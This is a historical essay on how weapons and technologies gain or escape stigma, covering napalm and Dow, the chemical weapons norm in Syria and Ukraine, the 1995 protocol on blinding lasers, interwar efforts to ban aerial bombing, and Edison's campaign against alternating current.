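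Stigma did attach to a chemical company in the 1960s. From 1965 Dow Chemical made napalm, a jellied fuel that sticks to skin as it burns, for American forces in Vietnam. Students protested against Dow's recruiters on campuses across the United States. At the University of Wisconsin in October 1967, police with clubs broke up a sit-in, leaving dozens of people injured. Protesters also called for a boycott of Saran Wrap, Dow's plastic kitchen film. Dow said it had a duty to the government and kept making napalm until 1969, when it lost the contract to another bidder.

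Dow was an easier target than most military suppliers because it recruited on campuses and sold household goods under its own brands. The protesters blamed Dow for knowingly supplying a particular weapon. They did not object to polystyrene, one of napalm's main ingredients, and people went on buying it. The company remained one of the largest in its industry, so the damage to its standing was limited. Price writes that napalm itself has largely disappeared from the battlefield, in large part because of the controversy over Vietnam, even though it is an incendiary and falls outside the chemical weapons ban.

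### The norm after Syria and Ukraine

By July 2023 the countries in the convention had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, the OPCW reported in its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2023). Syria, which joined in 2013 after a nerve gas attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta, had not declared everything, and Bashar al-Assad's government went on using chemical weapons after joining. In January 2026 the OPCW found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a gas cylinder on a cave system at Kafr Zeita in 2016, injuring 35 people.

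The other members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, which they had never done to any country before. They restored those rights in July 2026, after Assad's fall, to reward the new government for its cooperation, according to the Associated Press's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Two months earlier, inspectors had found hidden munitions, including rockets of the type that struck Ghouta, as UN Geneva (2026) reported. The stigma had attached to Assad's government, and its successor could begin to shed it by giving up the weapons.

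In Ukraine the allegations mostly concern CS, a tear gas that police forces use lawfully but that the convention forbids as a method of warfare. On 28 February 2025 Ukrainian border guards fired at a small drone approaching their dugout near the village of Mariivka, and it crashed with two grenades. Two laboratories independently found CS or related chemicals in the grenades and in nearby soil and plants, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit on the Activities Carried Out* (2025). Ukraine has since counted more than 14,000 cases of Russian forces using tear gas and other toxic chemicals, according to Reuters' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*. Western intelligence agencies believe the Russians use tear gas to drive soldiers out of trenches and then shoot them. Russia denies using illegal munitions and accuses Ukraine of doing so.

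Edwards and Cacciatori warned in 2016 that the norm against chemical weapons was most likely to erode through supposedly non-lethal chemicals that governments already use at home. Defining chemical weapons by their purpose protects industry and policing, but it also lets an army buy its gas openly and hide only how it uses it. Soldiers may also struggle to see tear gas as monstrous when their own police carry it.

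When both sides in Syria denied using gas, Price (2013) argued that their denials reinforced the taboo, because they showed that neither side expected to be accepted as a legitimate government if it admitted using gas. The Russian denials fit this argument, although a government might also deny using gas to avoid sanctions. There is some sign that Russia has also lost standing. In November 2026 it failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council, with 46 votes to Poland's 117 and Estonia's 111, according to UA.News' *Russia lost the election to the OPCW's governing body*. But many of the governments that voted also oppose its invasion of Ukraine, so the vote does not measure disgust at gas alone.

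The OPCW has not said who used the tear gas. It cannot open an investigation on its own initiative, as Arias told members in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025), and its standing mandate to identify perpetrators covers only Syria. In November 2026, 34 countries and the European Union called for the OPCW to identify those responsible in Ukraine. Until its members agree, the accusation comes mainly from Ukraine and its supporters, which makes it easier for other governments to ignore.

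## The ban on blinding lasers

Lasers measure distances, guide bombs, carry data and reshape corneas. In 1995, governments adopted a ban on using laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, and 111 countries have agreed to it. Armies may still use lasers for almost anything else, including killing people, and surgeons, telephone companies and artillery crews went on using them as before. The ban is the closest precedent for a narrow prohibition within a general-purpose technology.

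### The weapons and the Red Cross

*Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995) reports that Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973. Sweden tried again with Switzerland in 1986, at an international Red Cross conference. A few governments that wanted such weapons blocked the proposal, and most others thought the weapons were science fiction. Doswald-Beck (1996) describes what followed in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*. She was a senior lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, and took part in the negotiations.

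The ICRC held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. At the first, the experts considered whether anyone was likely to make blinding lasers in quantity, and at the second they examined the engineering and the damage to the eye. At the third, they compared blindness with other battle injuries, because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. At the last, 37 officials from 22 countries disagreed about whether existing law forbade blinding soldiers, but most participants wanted a specific rule. Many officials outside these meetings were harder to persuade. They accepted that war should spare civilians but doubted there should be limits on injuring enemy soldiers, and a laser neither killed its victim nor hit people at random.

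By the early 1990s several armies were developing portable lasers. The United States sent two models, Stingray and Dazer, to the Gulf War but did not use them. Its most advanced project was the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), which fitted on an M-16 rifle. Officially the LCMS was for finding and disabling enemy optics such as gun sights, but the US Army acknowledged that it could burn out a human retina from 3,000 feet. In spring 1995 the Chinese arms company Norinco advertised a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in South-East Asia. According to the sales leaflet, one of its main uses was "to injure or dizzy the eyes of an enemy combatant". Doswald-Beck thinks the advertisement helped the campaign, because governments could no longer treat the weapon as something far off or assume that only a few armies would have it.

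The campaigners also drew on the stigma against poison gas. In 1994 the ICRC published a brochure called *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?*, whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War.

### How American policy changed

The opportunity for a ban came from the campaign against landmines. To tighten the rules on mines, governments had agreed to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members restrict particular weapons by consensus. The CCW's rules are divided into protocols, and Sweden insisted on leaving room for a new one. At a preparatory meeting in January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol on lasers and only the United States opposed having one at all. The American delegate argued that a protocol would cause too many difficulties for legitimate military lasers.

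In May the campaign group Human Rights Watch (1995) published details of ten American laser weapon programmes. In July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry, asking for a policy against deliberate blinding. The Pentagon argued over the question all summer. On 31 August the Army signed a contract for 50 LCMS prototypes, and the next day Perry announced that the department prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and would support negotiations. He added that other lasers were vital to the armed forces.

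Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), published that month, warned that Perry's wording seemed to protect the LCMS because the Army described it as a weapon against optics. But on 5 October the Pentagon ordered the Army to stop the programme. On 13 October the review conference in Vienna adopted the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons (Protocol IV). The protocol was the conference's only success, as the talks on landmines ended in deadlock.

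Protocol IV took effect on 30 July 1998. *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* (2025), a list kept by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), shows that 111 of the convention's 128 parties had joined the protocol by March 2025. The United States joined in 2009.

### What the protocol forbids

Article 1 of the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) forbids the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whether blinding is their only combat function or one of several. It protects the naked eye and eyes behind glasses or contact lenses. Parties may not transfer such weapons to anyone, but they may make and store them. Ten countries also wanted to ban production, but four countries objected that this would require inspections and that there was no time to negotiate them.

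The phrase about combat functions settled a dispute over the word "specifically". The French delegation took it to mean "exclusively", which would have allowed any weapon with a second purpose. The Americans said the word also covered weapons for which blinding was only one function, and the ICRC persuaded the conference to write that meaning into the text.

Article 2 requires governments to take "all feasible precautions" against permanent blindness when they use other lasers, including by training their soldiers. An earlier draft would have forbidden anyone to use a laser beam to blind people as a method of warfare. Britain and the United States feared that soldiers who blinded someone by accident would face war crimes charges, and the German delegation replied that the conference should worry about the victims instead. The final version places the duty on governments. Article 3 exempts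 blindness that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate military use, "including laser systems used against optical equipment".

Article 4 defines permanent blindness as an incurable and seriously disabling loss of sight, equivalent to being unable to see at 20 feet what a person with normal sight can see at 200. An eye specialist told the delegates that this test measured blurring, such as that caused by cataracts, and was a poor guide to laser injuries, which destroy patches of the retina. The delegates kept the test because it was the only internationally recognized measure.

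The protocol sets no limit on a laser's power or wavelength. Lamberth and Scharre note that by banning an intended use, governments avoided having to predict how lasers would develop. A power limit would also have been hard to write, because one low enough to exclude blinding weapons might have excluded some ordinary range-finders too. Haystead (1997), in *Optical warfare*, lists a tank range-finder with a ruby laser that could endanger the naked eye ten miles away. The protocol therefore relies on purpose, much as the general purpose criterion does for chemicals, though the test is what the designer intended rather than what the owner plans to do.

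Applied to particular devices, the rules work out roughly as follows.

| Device | Position under the protocol |
|---|---|
| Range-finder | Lawful. Article 3 exempts accidental blinding, but the state must take precautions against it. |
| Dazzler, which dazzles people for a short time | Lawful if its designers meant the effect to be temporary. |
| Weapon meant to blind people permanently | Unlawful to use or transfer, even if it also has another function. |
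| Weapon against optics, such as the LCMS | Disputed. |

The dispute over laser weapons used against optics matters because binoculars concentrate a laser beam on the user's retina, while the glass itself stays intact. Doswald-Beck argues that this injury cannot be called incidental, so Article 3's exemption does not cover it. Human Rights Watch and other groups saw the exemption as a loophole, and on a literal reading it is one, because Article 1 protects only unenhanced vision.

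### Horror or low military value

Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, said American policy changed because blinding "seemed something that many people were uncomfortable with" and because the armed forces had no identifiable need for it.

There is good evidence of the discomfort. Inter Press Service, a news agency, reported from the conference that a military psychologist working with the ICRC had found a special fear of blindness among soldiers. Lt. General Anthony Zinni, who commanded the American force in Somalia in early 1995, would not let his troops use their experimental lasers even to dazzle people. The strongest evidence comes from John Gresham, a deputy project manager in the Army office responsible for such equipment. He told Haystead that the "public stigma of laser weapons" had killed the LCMS, although he insisted that the Army had never intended to use it against people.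 Gresham had an interest in blaming public opinion instead of the product. Still, the Army had wanted the weapon enough to sign a contract, and a literal reading of the protocol would have let the Army continue.

People recoiled from blinding in particular, not simply from suffering. The protocol allows a laser that burns a soldier to death. *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?*, a guest post on the legal website Just Security, calls this an apparent anomaly and disputes the ICRC's claim that laser blindness allows no recovery. Human Rights Watch, which supported the ICRC, rejected the related argument that blinding is kinder than killing. It pointed out that a blinded soldier would probably be shot next, so the laser would make killing easier instead of replacing it.

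The case that blinding lasers had little military value is also strong. By some estimates, the United States had spent more than $400 million on them without fully fielding one. Human Rights Watch interviewed people who worked on the weapons and concluded that they would add little on a battlefield already full of guided weapons. To stop a sniper, for example, the beam had to line up exactly with the sniper's scope. Human Rights Watch was campaigning for a ban and had reason to play down the weapons' usefulness, but Lodal had no such motive and reached a similar view. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, also notes that a dazzler can often do the same job.

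Myron Wolbarsht, a professor of ophthalmology whom Haystead interviewed, believed that ordinary infantry could use blinding lasers to cause mass casualties, though others thought the weapons were feeble. ICRC studies estimated that if blinding became common practice, serious eye injuries might make up a quarter to a half of all casualties. Such a weapon would be most dangerous to a rich army with expensively trained soldiers, so the United States could expect to gain if everyone gave it up, whether or not American officials found it shameful. This suggests a third motive for the American change of policy. When the Pentagon cancelled the LCMS, its spokesman spoke of a chance to stop the "proliferation of a new and dangerous weapon".

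The exemptions give some idea of the relative strength of these motives. A range-finder can destroy a retina just as a weapon can, but no delegation would give up range-finders. Intention explains part of the difference, since a soldier measuring a distance is not trying to blind anyone. Usefulness probably explains part of it too, since Britain objected that a stricter rule would make its other weapons less accurate. Even the cancellation of the LCMS was partial, as the Army kept some of the money to develop a version that detects enemy optics without attacking them.

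If blinding lasers were both horrifying and dispensable, the ban can't show whether either condition would have been enough alone, or that stigma would hold back a weapon that armies badly wanted. Crootof lists a dozen conditions that help a ban succeed, including a clear scope, available substitutes and a weapon that armies have not yet adopted. The blinding laser ban met most of them, so she rejects it as a model for banning autonomous weapons, which is how Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* uses it.

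The case also provides little evidence about whether lasers as a whole could have become disreputable, since nobody tried to make them so. Human Rights Watch praised range-finders and target designators for helping armies hit military targets accurately. Campaigners were able to ask people to condemn deliberate blinding without asking them to think badly of lasers.

### Compliance since 1995

Doswald-Beck called Protocol IV the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that no army had yet used in battle. But the 1899 ban on gas projectiles was another, and the lasers may already have been used. Haystead repeats reports that Vietnamese forces blinded Chinese soldiers with lasers in the 1970s and that a British naval laser may have contributed to the loss of three Argentine aircraft in 1982. No documentary evidence supports the first report, and the second is unconfirmed.

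The early signs after 1995 were good. Norinco seems to have withdrawn its laser from sale, and American units testing Stingray used it only to detect optics. By 1998 the Pentagon had cancelled several programmes, but Human Rights Watch's *HRW questions US laser programs blinding laser weapon ban becomes international law* (1998) reported that the department appeared to be turning others into dazzlers "with just a less apparent blinding attribute".

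Dazzlers are the weak point in the ban. The protocol allows them because their designers intend a temporary effect, but a laser that dazzles someone at one distance will permanently blind someone who is close enough. Wolbarsht thought the margin was so small that in daylight a beam strong enough to dazzle would almost always do lasting damage. American troops later used dazzlers in Iraq. Whether a driver approaching a checkpoint is dazzled or blinded depends on how far away he is and how carefully the soldier follows the instructions.

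In 2015 Crootof wrote that no party had ever violated the protocol and that no state had used a permanently blinding laser in armed conflict. CNAS judged in 2022 that the ban had worked "remarkably well to date", and Lamberth and Scharre still counted it a success a year later. These assessments rest on public evidence, because the protocol provides for no inspections. Austria proposed that parties at least consult each other about suspected problems, but the conference ran out of time to consider the proposal.

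A designer's intent is also hard to prove. In 1995 the evidence came from Norinco's leaflet and from an Army legal memorandum that Human Rights Watch obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Manufacturers can avoid leaving such evidence. Even before the ban, Doswald-Beck noticed that technical articles had begun to mention dazzling and leave out permanent blindness.

The newest military lasers are far more powerful and mostly have other targets. In September 2025 China paraded the LY-1, a laser weapon for warships, and in December Israel's armed forces received Iron Beam, which burns through rockets and drones. A beam of that strength can destroy an eye, but the protocol permits the weapon unless its designers also meant it to blind people. Governments that use such a weapon must still take precautions against blinding pilots and bystanders.

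Aiming a laser at an aircraft is not necessarily a violation either. In July 2025 Germany accused a Chinese warship of pointing one at a German surveillance plane over the Red Sea, which China denied. Even if the accusation is true, the ship broke Article 1 only if the laser was designed to cause permanent blindness.

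## Attempts to prohibit military aviation before 1940

Governments tried for forty years to keep bombing, and sometimes military aircraft altogether, out of war. In the early 1930s some even proposed putting the world's airlines under international control so that a ban on bombers could work. These efforts failed, and in the Second World War air forces destroyed whole cities. The attempts still matter to the popular argument that some technologies, including aviation, were too useful to acquire a stigma, because they show what people objected to in military flying.

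### The balloon declarations of 1899 and 1907

In December 1898 the Russian government suggested that a peace conference at The Hague prohibit dropping explosives from balloons. Armies had used balloons only on a small scale, and the first aeroplane flight was five years away. Most delegates thought such bombing cruel and unnecessary and were ready to ban it permanently, but after an American delegate reopened the question, they agreed to a five-year ban. The International Peace Conference's *Declaration (IV,1)* covered balloons and "other new methods of a similar nature". It applied only to wars between countries that had accepted it and stopped applying if a country that had not accepted it joined the fighting.

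The ban ran out in September 1905. By the time governments met again in 1907, aircraft had improved and the great powers were more cautious. The conference drew up a new declaration, to last until the end of a third peace conference. But France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia stayed out of it, according to *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899* on the Swedish legal website lagen.nu. Of the great powers, only Britain and the United States ratified it. France had accepted the earlier ban, as the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives* shows. The third conference never met, so the 1907 declaration is formally still in force.

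This history fits the view that states give up the weapons they don't value. The delegates of 1899 renounced aerial bombing when hardly anyone could do it, and most of the great powers lost interest in the ban once bombing looked practical. The same conference's ban on gas shells grew stronger, perhaps because poison was already considered disgraceful, while a bomb dropped from above resembled a shell fired from a gun.

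The 1907 conference also added the words "by whatever means" to the ban on bombarding undefended towns in the general law of land warfare. The Peace Palace Library's *Air Warfare and International Law* points out that there was still no rule against indiscriminate bombardment of civilians in defended places.

An Italian airman dropped bombs near Tripoli in 1911. In the First World War, Germany carried out 51 airship raids and 27 aeroplane raids on Britain, which killed about 1,400 people, by CNAS's count. Londoners called the airships "baby-killers", but the stigma attached to the enemy rather than to bombing from the air. Allied raids killed 746 German civilians in the same war, and Britain went on to build an air force around long-range bombing.

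### The air warfare rules of 1923

The Washington conference of 1921–22, which tried to ban poison gas completely, referred the question of aircraft to a commission of lawyers. Six countries sent delegations, with military officers as advisers. The commission did not seek a ban, because it considered the aircraft "a potent engine of war" and thought no country would restrict itself when others might not.

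The Commission of Jurists' *Rules concerning the Control of Wireless Telegraphy in Time of War* (1923), which dealt with radio as well as aircraft, regulated targets instead of prohibiting military aviation. It forbade bombing to terrorize civilians but allowed air forces to attack troops, military works and depots, important arms factories, and transport lines in military use.

The delegations argued most about bombing towns far from the front. The Dutch and the Japanese wanted to forbid it. The Italians would have allowed attacks on military targets in these towns if no civilian came to harm, and the Americans wanted only to require commanders to weigh the danger to civilians against the importance of the target. The final text forbade an attack there if the crew could not hit the target without bombing civilians indiscriminately. Near the front, a crew could bomb a town if the troops there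 seemed important enough to justify the risk to civilians. A bomber crew could hardly make these judgements at night, so the rules were harder to follow than a ban on gas, which requires a soldier to know only what he is firing.

The rules never became a treaty. In April 1930 a British minister told Parliament that not all the powers had agreed to them (Hansard, 1930). *Air Bombardment Regulation* (U.S. Naval Institute, 1934) observed that people who feared air raids still turned to the rules for comfort.

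### The World Disarmament Conference

By then governments had tried something more ambitious at the World Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva in February 1932 under the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations. Zaidi (2021) writes in *Technological Internationalism*, on the Cambridge University Press blog, that plans for a world organization with its own air force were serious proposals for peace in these decades, though they sound like science fiction. He traces the fear of bombing partly to aviation's rapid progress and how easily aeroplanes crossed borders.

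Stanley Baldwin, a senior member of the British government, expressed this fear most famously in November 1932, when he said that "the bomber will always get through". He thought the only defence was to "kill more women and children more quickly than the enemy". But he did not ask for more bombers. According to *World police for world peace* (2009), he spoke favourably, though without much hope, of abolishing the world's air forces and putting civil aviation under international control.

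On 23 July 1932 the conference adopted a resolution that absolutely prohibited air attacks on civilians and would abolish all bombing between the parties if they could agree on how to make the rule effective. In *Report Submitted to the Bureau on the Question of Air Forces*, Salvador de Madariaga (1932) warned that the prohibition on attacking civilians would stay "purely theoretical" unless states also confined bombing to military targets or gave it up. He also noted that the conference's air experts had failed to agree on which aircraft counted as offensive weapons.

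### Why a ban on bombers led to the airlines

In 1932, bombers and airliners were both large aeroplanes that could carry a heavy load a long way. Mounting weapons on a civil aircraft was enough to convert it into a military one, according to the League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932). The rules that lawyers drafted in 1923 already allowed a country at war to convert its civil aircraft, as long as it did so on its own territory.

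Disarmament would have given governments more reason to fear each other's airliners. While countries kept large air forces, converted airliners were a minor worry because they were poor substitutes for real bombers. But if every country scrapped its bombers, converted airliners would be the best bombers left. If one country had 200 large airliners and its rival had 20, the first would then have a tenfold advantage in potential bombers.

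The fear was reasonable, because a few years later, in the Spanish Civil War, German crews dropped bombs from the Junkers Ju 52, a type that Lufthansa used as an airliner. The conference's experts had agreed that abolishing or even limiting air forces depended on preventing the military use of civil aviation. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, large aircraft had low distinguishability, and their growing use by airlines made close supervision burdensome.

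Delegates considered dealing with the problem by limiting the size of civil aircraft, inspecting how manufacturers built them, or changing who owned them. A size limit would have held back the airlines. The French also admitted that weight alone might not be a reliable measure and suggested that engine power might have to count too.

France preferred to change who owned aircraft. The League of Nations' *Proposals of the French Delegation* (1932) and the memorandum that followed would have let national airlines and private owners fly only aircraft below a certain weight. International Air Transport Unions, each covering a large part of the world, would control all heavier aircraft, plan the routes, supervise the companies that flew them, and share out orders for new aircraft among the members' factories. The companies would draw their pilots from the member countries in fair proportion. Governments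 would promise never to seize the aircraft, and the League would have a permanent right to requisition them.

The French plan also divided military aircraft by weight. The heaviest bombers would go to the League for an international air force. Countries could keep medium-sized ones only if they agreed to lend them to the League against an aggressor, and could keep light ones freely. A country that suffered an illegal air attack could respond with everything it had. France called international control of civil aviation the "necessary condition" for these arrangements.

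Under the plan, a government about to start a war could still break its promise and seize the international airliners on its airfields. Critics at the time worried more about the League's new power. The Spectator (1932) objected that the plan implied an armed super-state. The Rotorua Morning Post (1932) reported that early German, Italian and American opinion was also unfavourable.

The League of Nations' *Draft Convention* (1933), which Britain submitted in March of that year, proposed inspecting civil aircraft. Governments would forbid manufacturers to design civil aircraft for war or to include features that made weapons easier to fit. They would report every civil aircraft to the League, whose inspectors could visit at any reasonable time. If an inspector found a breach, the government would have to suspend or cancel the aircraft's licence while it investigated. Inspections could have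 caught a disguised bomber, but not an ordinary airliner large enough to carry bombs.

The draft also accepted the "complete abolition of bombing from the air", with one exception. It limited military aeroplanes to three tons unladen, although troop carriers and flying boats could be heavier. Six powers, including Britain, France and the United States, could keep 500 aeroplanes each. A permanent commission would work out how to abolish military aircraft altogether, if it found an effective way to supervise civil aviation. The bombing ban had no time limit, and governments could not suspend it in wartime, although they could suspend most of the treaty. The draft gave the ban on gas the same protection.

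Aviation's civilian value hindered attempts to prohibit its military use. A member of Parliament asked the prime minister to promise that no scheme of control would impede civil aviation, according to a November 1932 newspaper report, *Britain's Scheme*. In February 1933 Anthony Eden, then a junior foreign minister, told the conference that unregulated air development would "bring stark tragedy in its train". The American delegate, Hugh Gibson, replied that the geography of the United States ruled out the proposed control, as British Official Wireless' *British Proposals* reported.

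The popular argument is partly right about aviation. Civil aviation was too valuable for governments to sacrifice, and this helped bombers escape a ban. People still condemned bombing, but nobody could reliably distinguish the bombers they wanted to abolish from the airliners they wanted to keep, so governments could not discuss a ban without involving the airlines.

The ban might still have failed for political reasons. The 1919 peace treaty had forbidden Germany an air force, and the British draft gave it no allowance of aeroplanes. Countries without an allowance would have to stay at their level of 1 January 1933, which for Germany was officially zero. Germany, by then under Hitler, left the conference in October 1933.

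### Bombing in "outlying regions"

The exception in the British draft allowed bombing "for police purposes in certain outlying regions". Britain had bombed towns in Afghanistan and used aircraft in Somaliland in 1919 and 1920, and since October 1922 its air force had been responsible for keeping control of Iraq.

The bombing ban passed its first reading in May 1933, but the exception drew strong criticism. According to the Press Association's *Aerial Bombing*, critics asked sarcastically why remote regions should enjoy fruits of civilization that people closer to the capital had to do without. Hansard's *Disarmament Conference (British Air Policy)* records that the Labour leader, George Lansbury, pressed Baldwin in the House of Commons to reconsider. Baldwin stood by the policy. Captain Harold Balfour, another member, defended aircraft as the "sole economical means" of meeting Britain's treaty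 obligations in certain territories, and said that going back to ground warfare would cause heavier casualties (Hansard, 1933).

The exception damaged the ban in two ways. A government that policed distant territory by bombing needed bombs, aircraft and trained crews, which it could also use against a neighbour. The exception also made the moral case against bombing look insincere, since the same government called bombing intolerable in Europe but defended it in Iraq as economical. Whether bombing was treated as disgraceful depended on who the victims were, as was also true of gas when Italy made excuses for using it on Ethiopians.

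In 1934 Arthur Henderson, president of the World Disarmament Conference, took a new plan to outlaw bombing to the French foreign minister, Louis Barthou. The plan still allowed police bombing in places such as north-west India and Morocco. Time reported that Barthou, whose country had bombers within four hours of Berlin and Rome, was not impressed.

### How restraint collapsed in 1940

Governments continued to condemn attacks on civilians after the conference failed. In 1938 the League declared unanimously that intentional bombing of civilians was illegal. When war broke out in September 1939, President Roosevelt asked the warring countries to promise not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities, provided their enemies did the same. Britain, France and Germany agreed.

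Germany then bombed Poland heavily. It argued that the old rule protected only undefended cities and that Warsaw had defences. CNAS thinks a more important reason was that Poland could hardly hit back. Hitler was more careful with Britain, which could hit back. He ordered attacks on aircraft factories and air bases, and reserved for himself the decision to carry out terror raids in reprisal.

This restraint weakened in stages. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,000 civilians in Rotterdam, and Allied newspapers reported 30,000 deaths. Britain began to bomb oil plants, railways and factories in German cities, but so inaccurately that it often hit the cities indiscriminately. On the night of 24 August several German crews lost their way and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return. Hitler then promised in a speech to "eradicate their cities", and Germany began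 the Blitz, its months-long bombing of London and other British towns.

CNAS attributes the collapse to accident, miscalculation and emotion, rather than to either side suddenly deciding it would gain from bombing civilians. The lost bombers and the false report from Rotterdam support this explanation. But a stray raid could lead to the Blitz only if governments chose to retaliate. Roosevelt had asked each side for a promise that was binding only if the other side kept it too. Such a promise is fragile because people on the ground can't tell a bomb that missed a factory from one aimed at a house. The simpler ban on gas held even while Britain and Germany were bombing each other's cities.

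The third explanation is military advantage. British air commanders had believed in bombing cities since the 1920s. Hugh Trenchard, who led the air force, claimed, apparently without evidence, that bombing had twenty times more effect on a population's morale than on property. After the fall of France, Britain had few other ways to attack Germany. German commanders, for their part, hoped that raids on London would draw British fighters into a decisive battle. In February 1942 the British government directed its bombers against the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers, a policy that navigational error cannot explain.

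Accident and retaliation probably explain the timing of the collapse, and the expected advantage explains why the bombing continued and grew. Neither suggests that stigma was much of a restraint. In Poland, where Germany had little retaliation to fear, the norm did not protect civilians. Its only apparent effect was that Germany still felt the need for a legal excuse.

### What people condemned

Some people blamed the technology itself. A pamphlet called *Frankenstein and his Monster* cast mankind as Frankenstein and the science of aviation as his monster. In the same passage, though, it declined to call the "nice-boy" airman, the scientist or the politician a criminal, and blamed the lack of international control. The passage expresses fear of a technology, or perhaps horror at it, but does not stigmatize it.

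Many of those who wanted to control aviation also admired it, and pilots and airlines stayed respectable throughout the period. Zaidi's *Technological Internationalism and World Order* describes how they came to see aircraft as the only weapon with which a world organization could enforce its decisions. The French plan would have given the heaviest bombers to the League instead of scrapping them. During the Second World War, internationalists in Britain and the United States still hoped that the aeroplane would spread prosperity. The book notes that their plans also served national business interests, since the British hoped that international control would protect their airlines from American competition, and most Americans preferred light regulation.

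The disgrace of attacking civilians from the air did survive. In 1977 governments adopted Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians, and attacks whose main purpose is to spread terror among them, much as the unratified rules of 1923 had done. Wilke and Doutaghi find in *Legal technologies* that the 1923 rules' ideas about civilians and targets still resonate today. The protocol also outlaws area bombing, in which an air force treats several separate military targets in a city as one large target, but it does not prohibit owning bombers.

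The protocol also forbids reprisals against civilians, which had spread the bombing from London to Berlin and back to London. Most countries have joined, though not the United States. When Britain ratified it in 1998, it reserved the right to take otherwise forbidden measures to stop an enemy that seriously and deliberately attacked civilians.

Governments could accept this law more easily in 1977 than they could have in 1940, because guided bombs had begun to give air forces a substitute for area bombing. They could now hit a bridge without flattening the district around it. As with gas, the evidence for the norm's strength lies mainly in the excuses governments make. Those that kill civilians from the air now usually say that the target was military or that the strike was a mistake. After an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul on 29 August 2021, seven of them children, the US military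 first said that it had hit an Islamic State operative, and weeks later admitted that it had not.

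## Early opposition to electricity and computers

Electricity and computing both met organized opposition in their early decades. In the 1880s, backers of direct current tried to link alternating current with executing criminals. In the 1960s and 1970s, Americans fought a plan for a government database, burned punch cards and bombed university computer centres. In the 1990s, the US government treated encryption software as a weapon. The popular argument is therefore wrong if it means that nobody tried to make these technologies disreputable. It is harder to say whether a stigma formed, because most opponents targeted something narrower than electricity or computing.

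### The campaign against alternating current

Thomas Edison's companies lit homes with direct current, which flows one way along a wire, at about 110 volts. In 1886 George Westinghouse began selling a system that used alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. Alternating current was much cheaper to send over a distance because transformers could raise its voltage before transmission and lower it before use. The power a line carries is its voltage times its current, but the power it loses as heat rises with the square of the current. At ten times the voltage, a line delivers the same power with a tenth of the current and loses a hundredth as much.

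Edison's system needed thick copper cables and power stations close to the customers. According to McGill University, he had trouble lighting bulbs even half a mile away. In 1887 a French syndicate cornered much of the world's copper, making his cables even more expensive.

High voltage also killed people. In June 1888 Harold Brown, a little-known electrical engineer, wrote to the New York *Evening Post* about three recent deaths, including that of a boy who had touched a stray telegraph wire. Brown wanted the law to limit alternating current to 300 volts. Westinghouse's street lines carried about 1,000 volts. At 300 volts the same wires would have wasted about eleven times as much power, so the limit would have removed most of the system's advantage.

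According to a book that Meaghan Good quotes on the website Executed Today, Brown experimented on dozens of stray dogs to make his case and announced that 300 volts of alternating current would kill a dog, while direct current took 1,000. At a public demonstration at Columbia College on 30 July, a dog survived direct current of up to 1,000 volts and then died from 300 volts of alternating current. The earlier shocks might have weakened it, so the test could not show which current was deadlier. Arthur Kennelly, who worked in Edison's laboratory and had helped Brown, conceded in a letter to the *Electrical Review* that September that a critic was right about what the experiment could prove.

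Brown presented himself as an independent campaigner for public safety, but his letters show that he worked closely with Edison's people. In a letter to Kennelly of 4 August 1888, he predicted that the demonstrations would get the 300-volt limit through the state legislature that autumn. He also asked Kennelly to send the bill for a voltmeter to Frank Hastings of the Edison Electric Light Company. Scientific American's *The Westinghouse/Edison Rivalry* reports that Edison was secretly paying Brown.

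### The electric chair

New York decided in 1888 to replace hanging with electrocution but had not settled which current to use. Edison had opposed capital punishment, yet in 1887 he recommended his rival's alternating current for executions, according to the communications firm Brunswick Group. In December 1888 Brown and Kennelly killed several calves and a horse at Edison's laboratory in front of a committee advising the state. The next day, Brown wrote to Kennelly that the state would certainly choose alternating current, which would "make my fight against its use for house lighting a much easier one".

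Brown planned to stigmatize a technology. He expected people to find the execution chamber repellent and hoped the feeling would spread to the same current in their homes. Westinghouse refused to sell the state any machines, but Brown supplied Westinghouse dynamos for executions anyway, as he told Edison in a letter of 13 May 1889. One of Edison's lawyers suggested calling an executed man "westinghoused", which would have attached the disgrace to a competitor's name.

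Brown also took the campaign to city governments. In Scranton, Pennsylvania, he pressed for a 300-volt limit just as a local company was preparing to install what he called the executioner's current. In correspondence with Hastings in February 1889, he asked for a few lines of support to show the mayor. The local Edison manager had already approved his recommendation.

New York executed William Kemmler, a convicted murderer, in the electric chair at Auburn prison on 6 August 1890. The first shock lasted 17 seconds, and a doctor pronounced him dead, but then witnesses saw him breathing. The second shock lasted more than a minute and burned him. The *New York Times* called the execution "far worse than hanging". People were disgusted by the method of execution, but householders didn't give up their electric lights because of it. New York kept the electric chair, and other states adopted it.

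### Why the campaign failed

*Harold P. Brown and the Executioner's Current* (Hughes, 1958) treats the affair as a macabre chapter in the history of marketing. Newspaper readers could see it that way as early as August 1889, when *The Sun*, a New York newspaper, accused Brown of taking money from one electric company to injure another.

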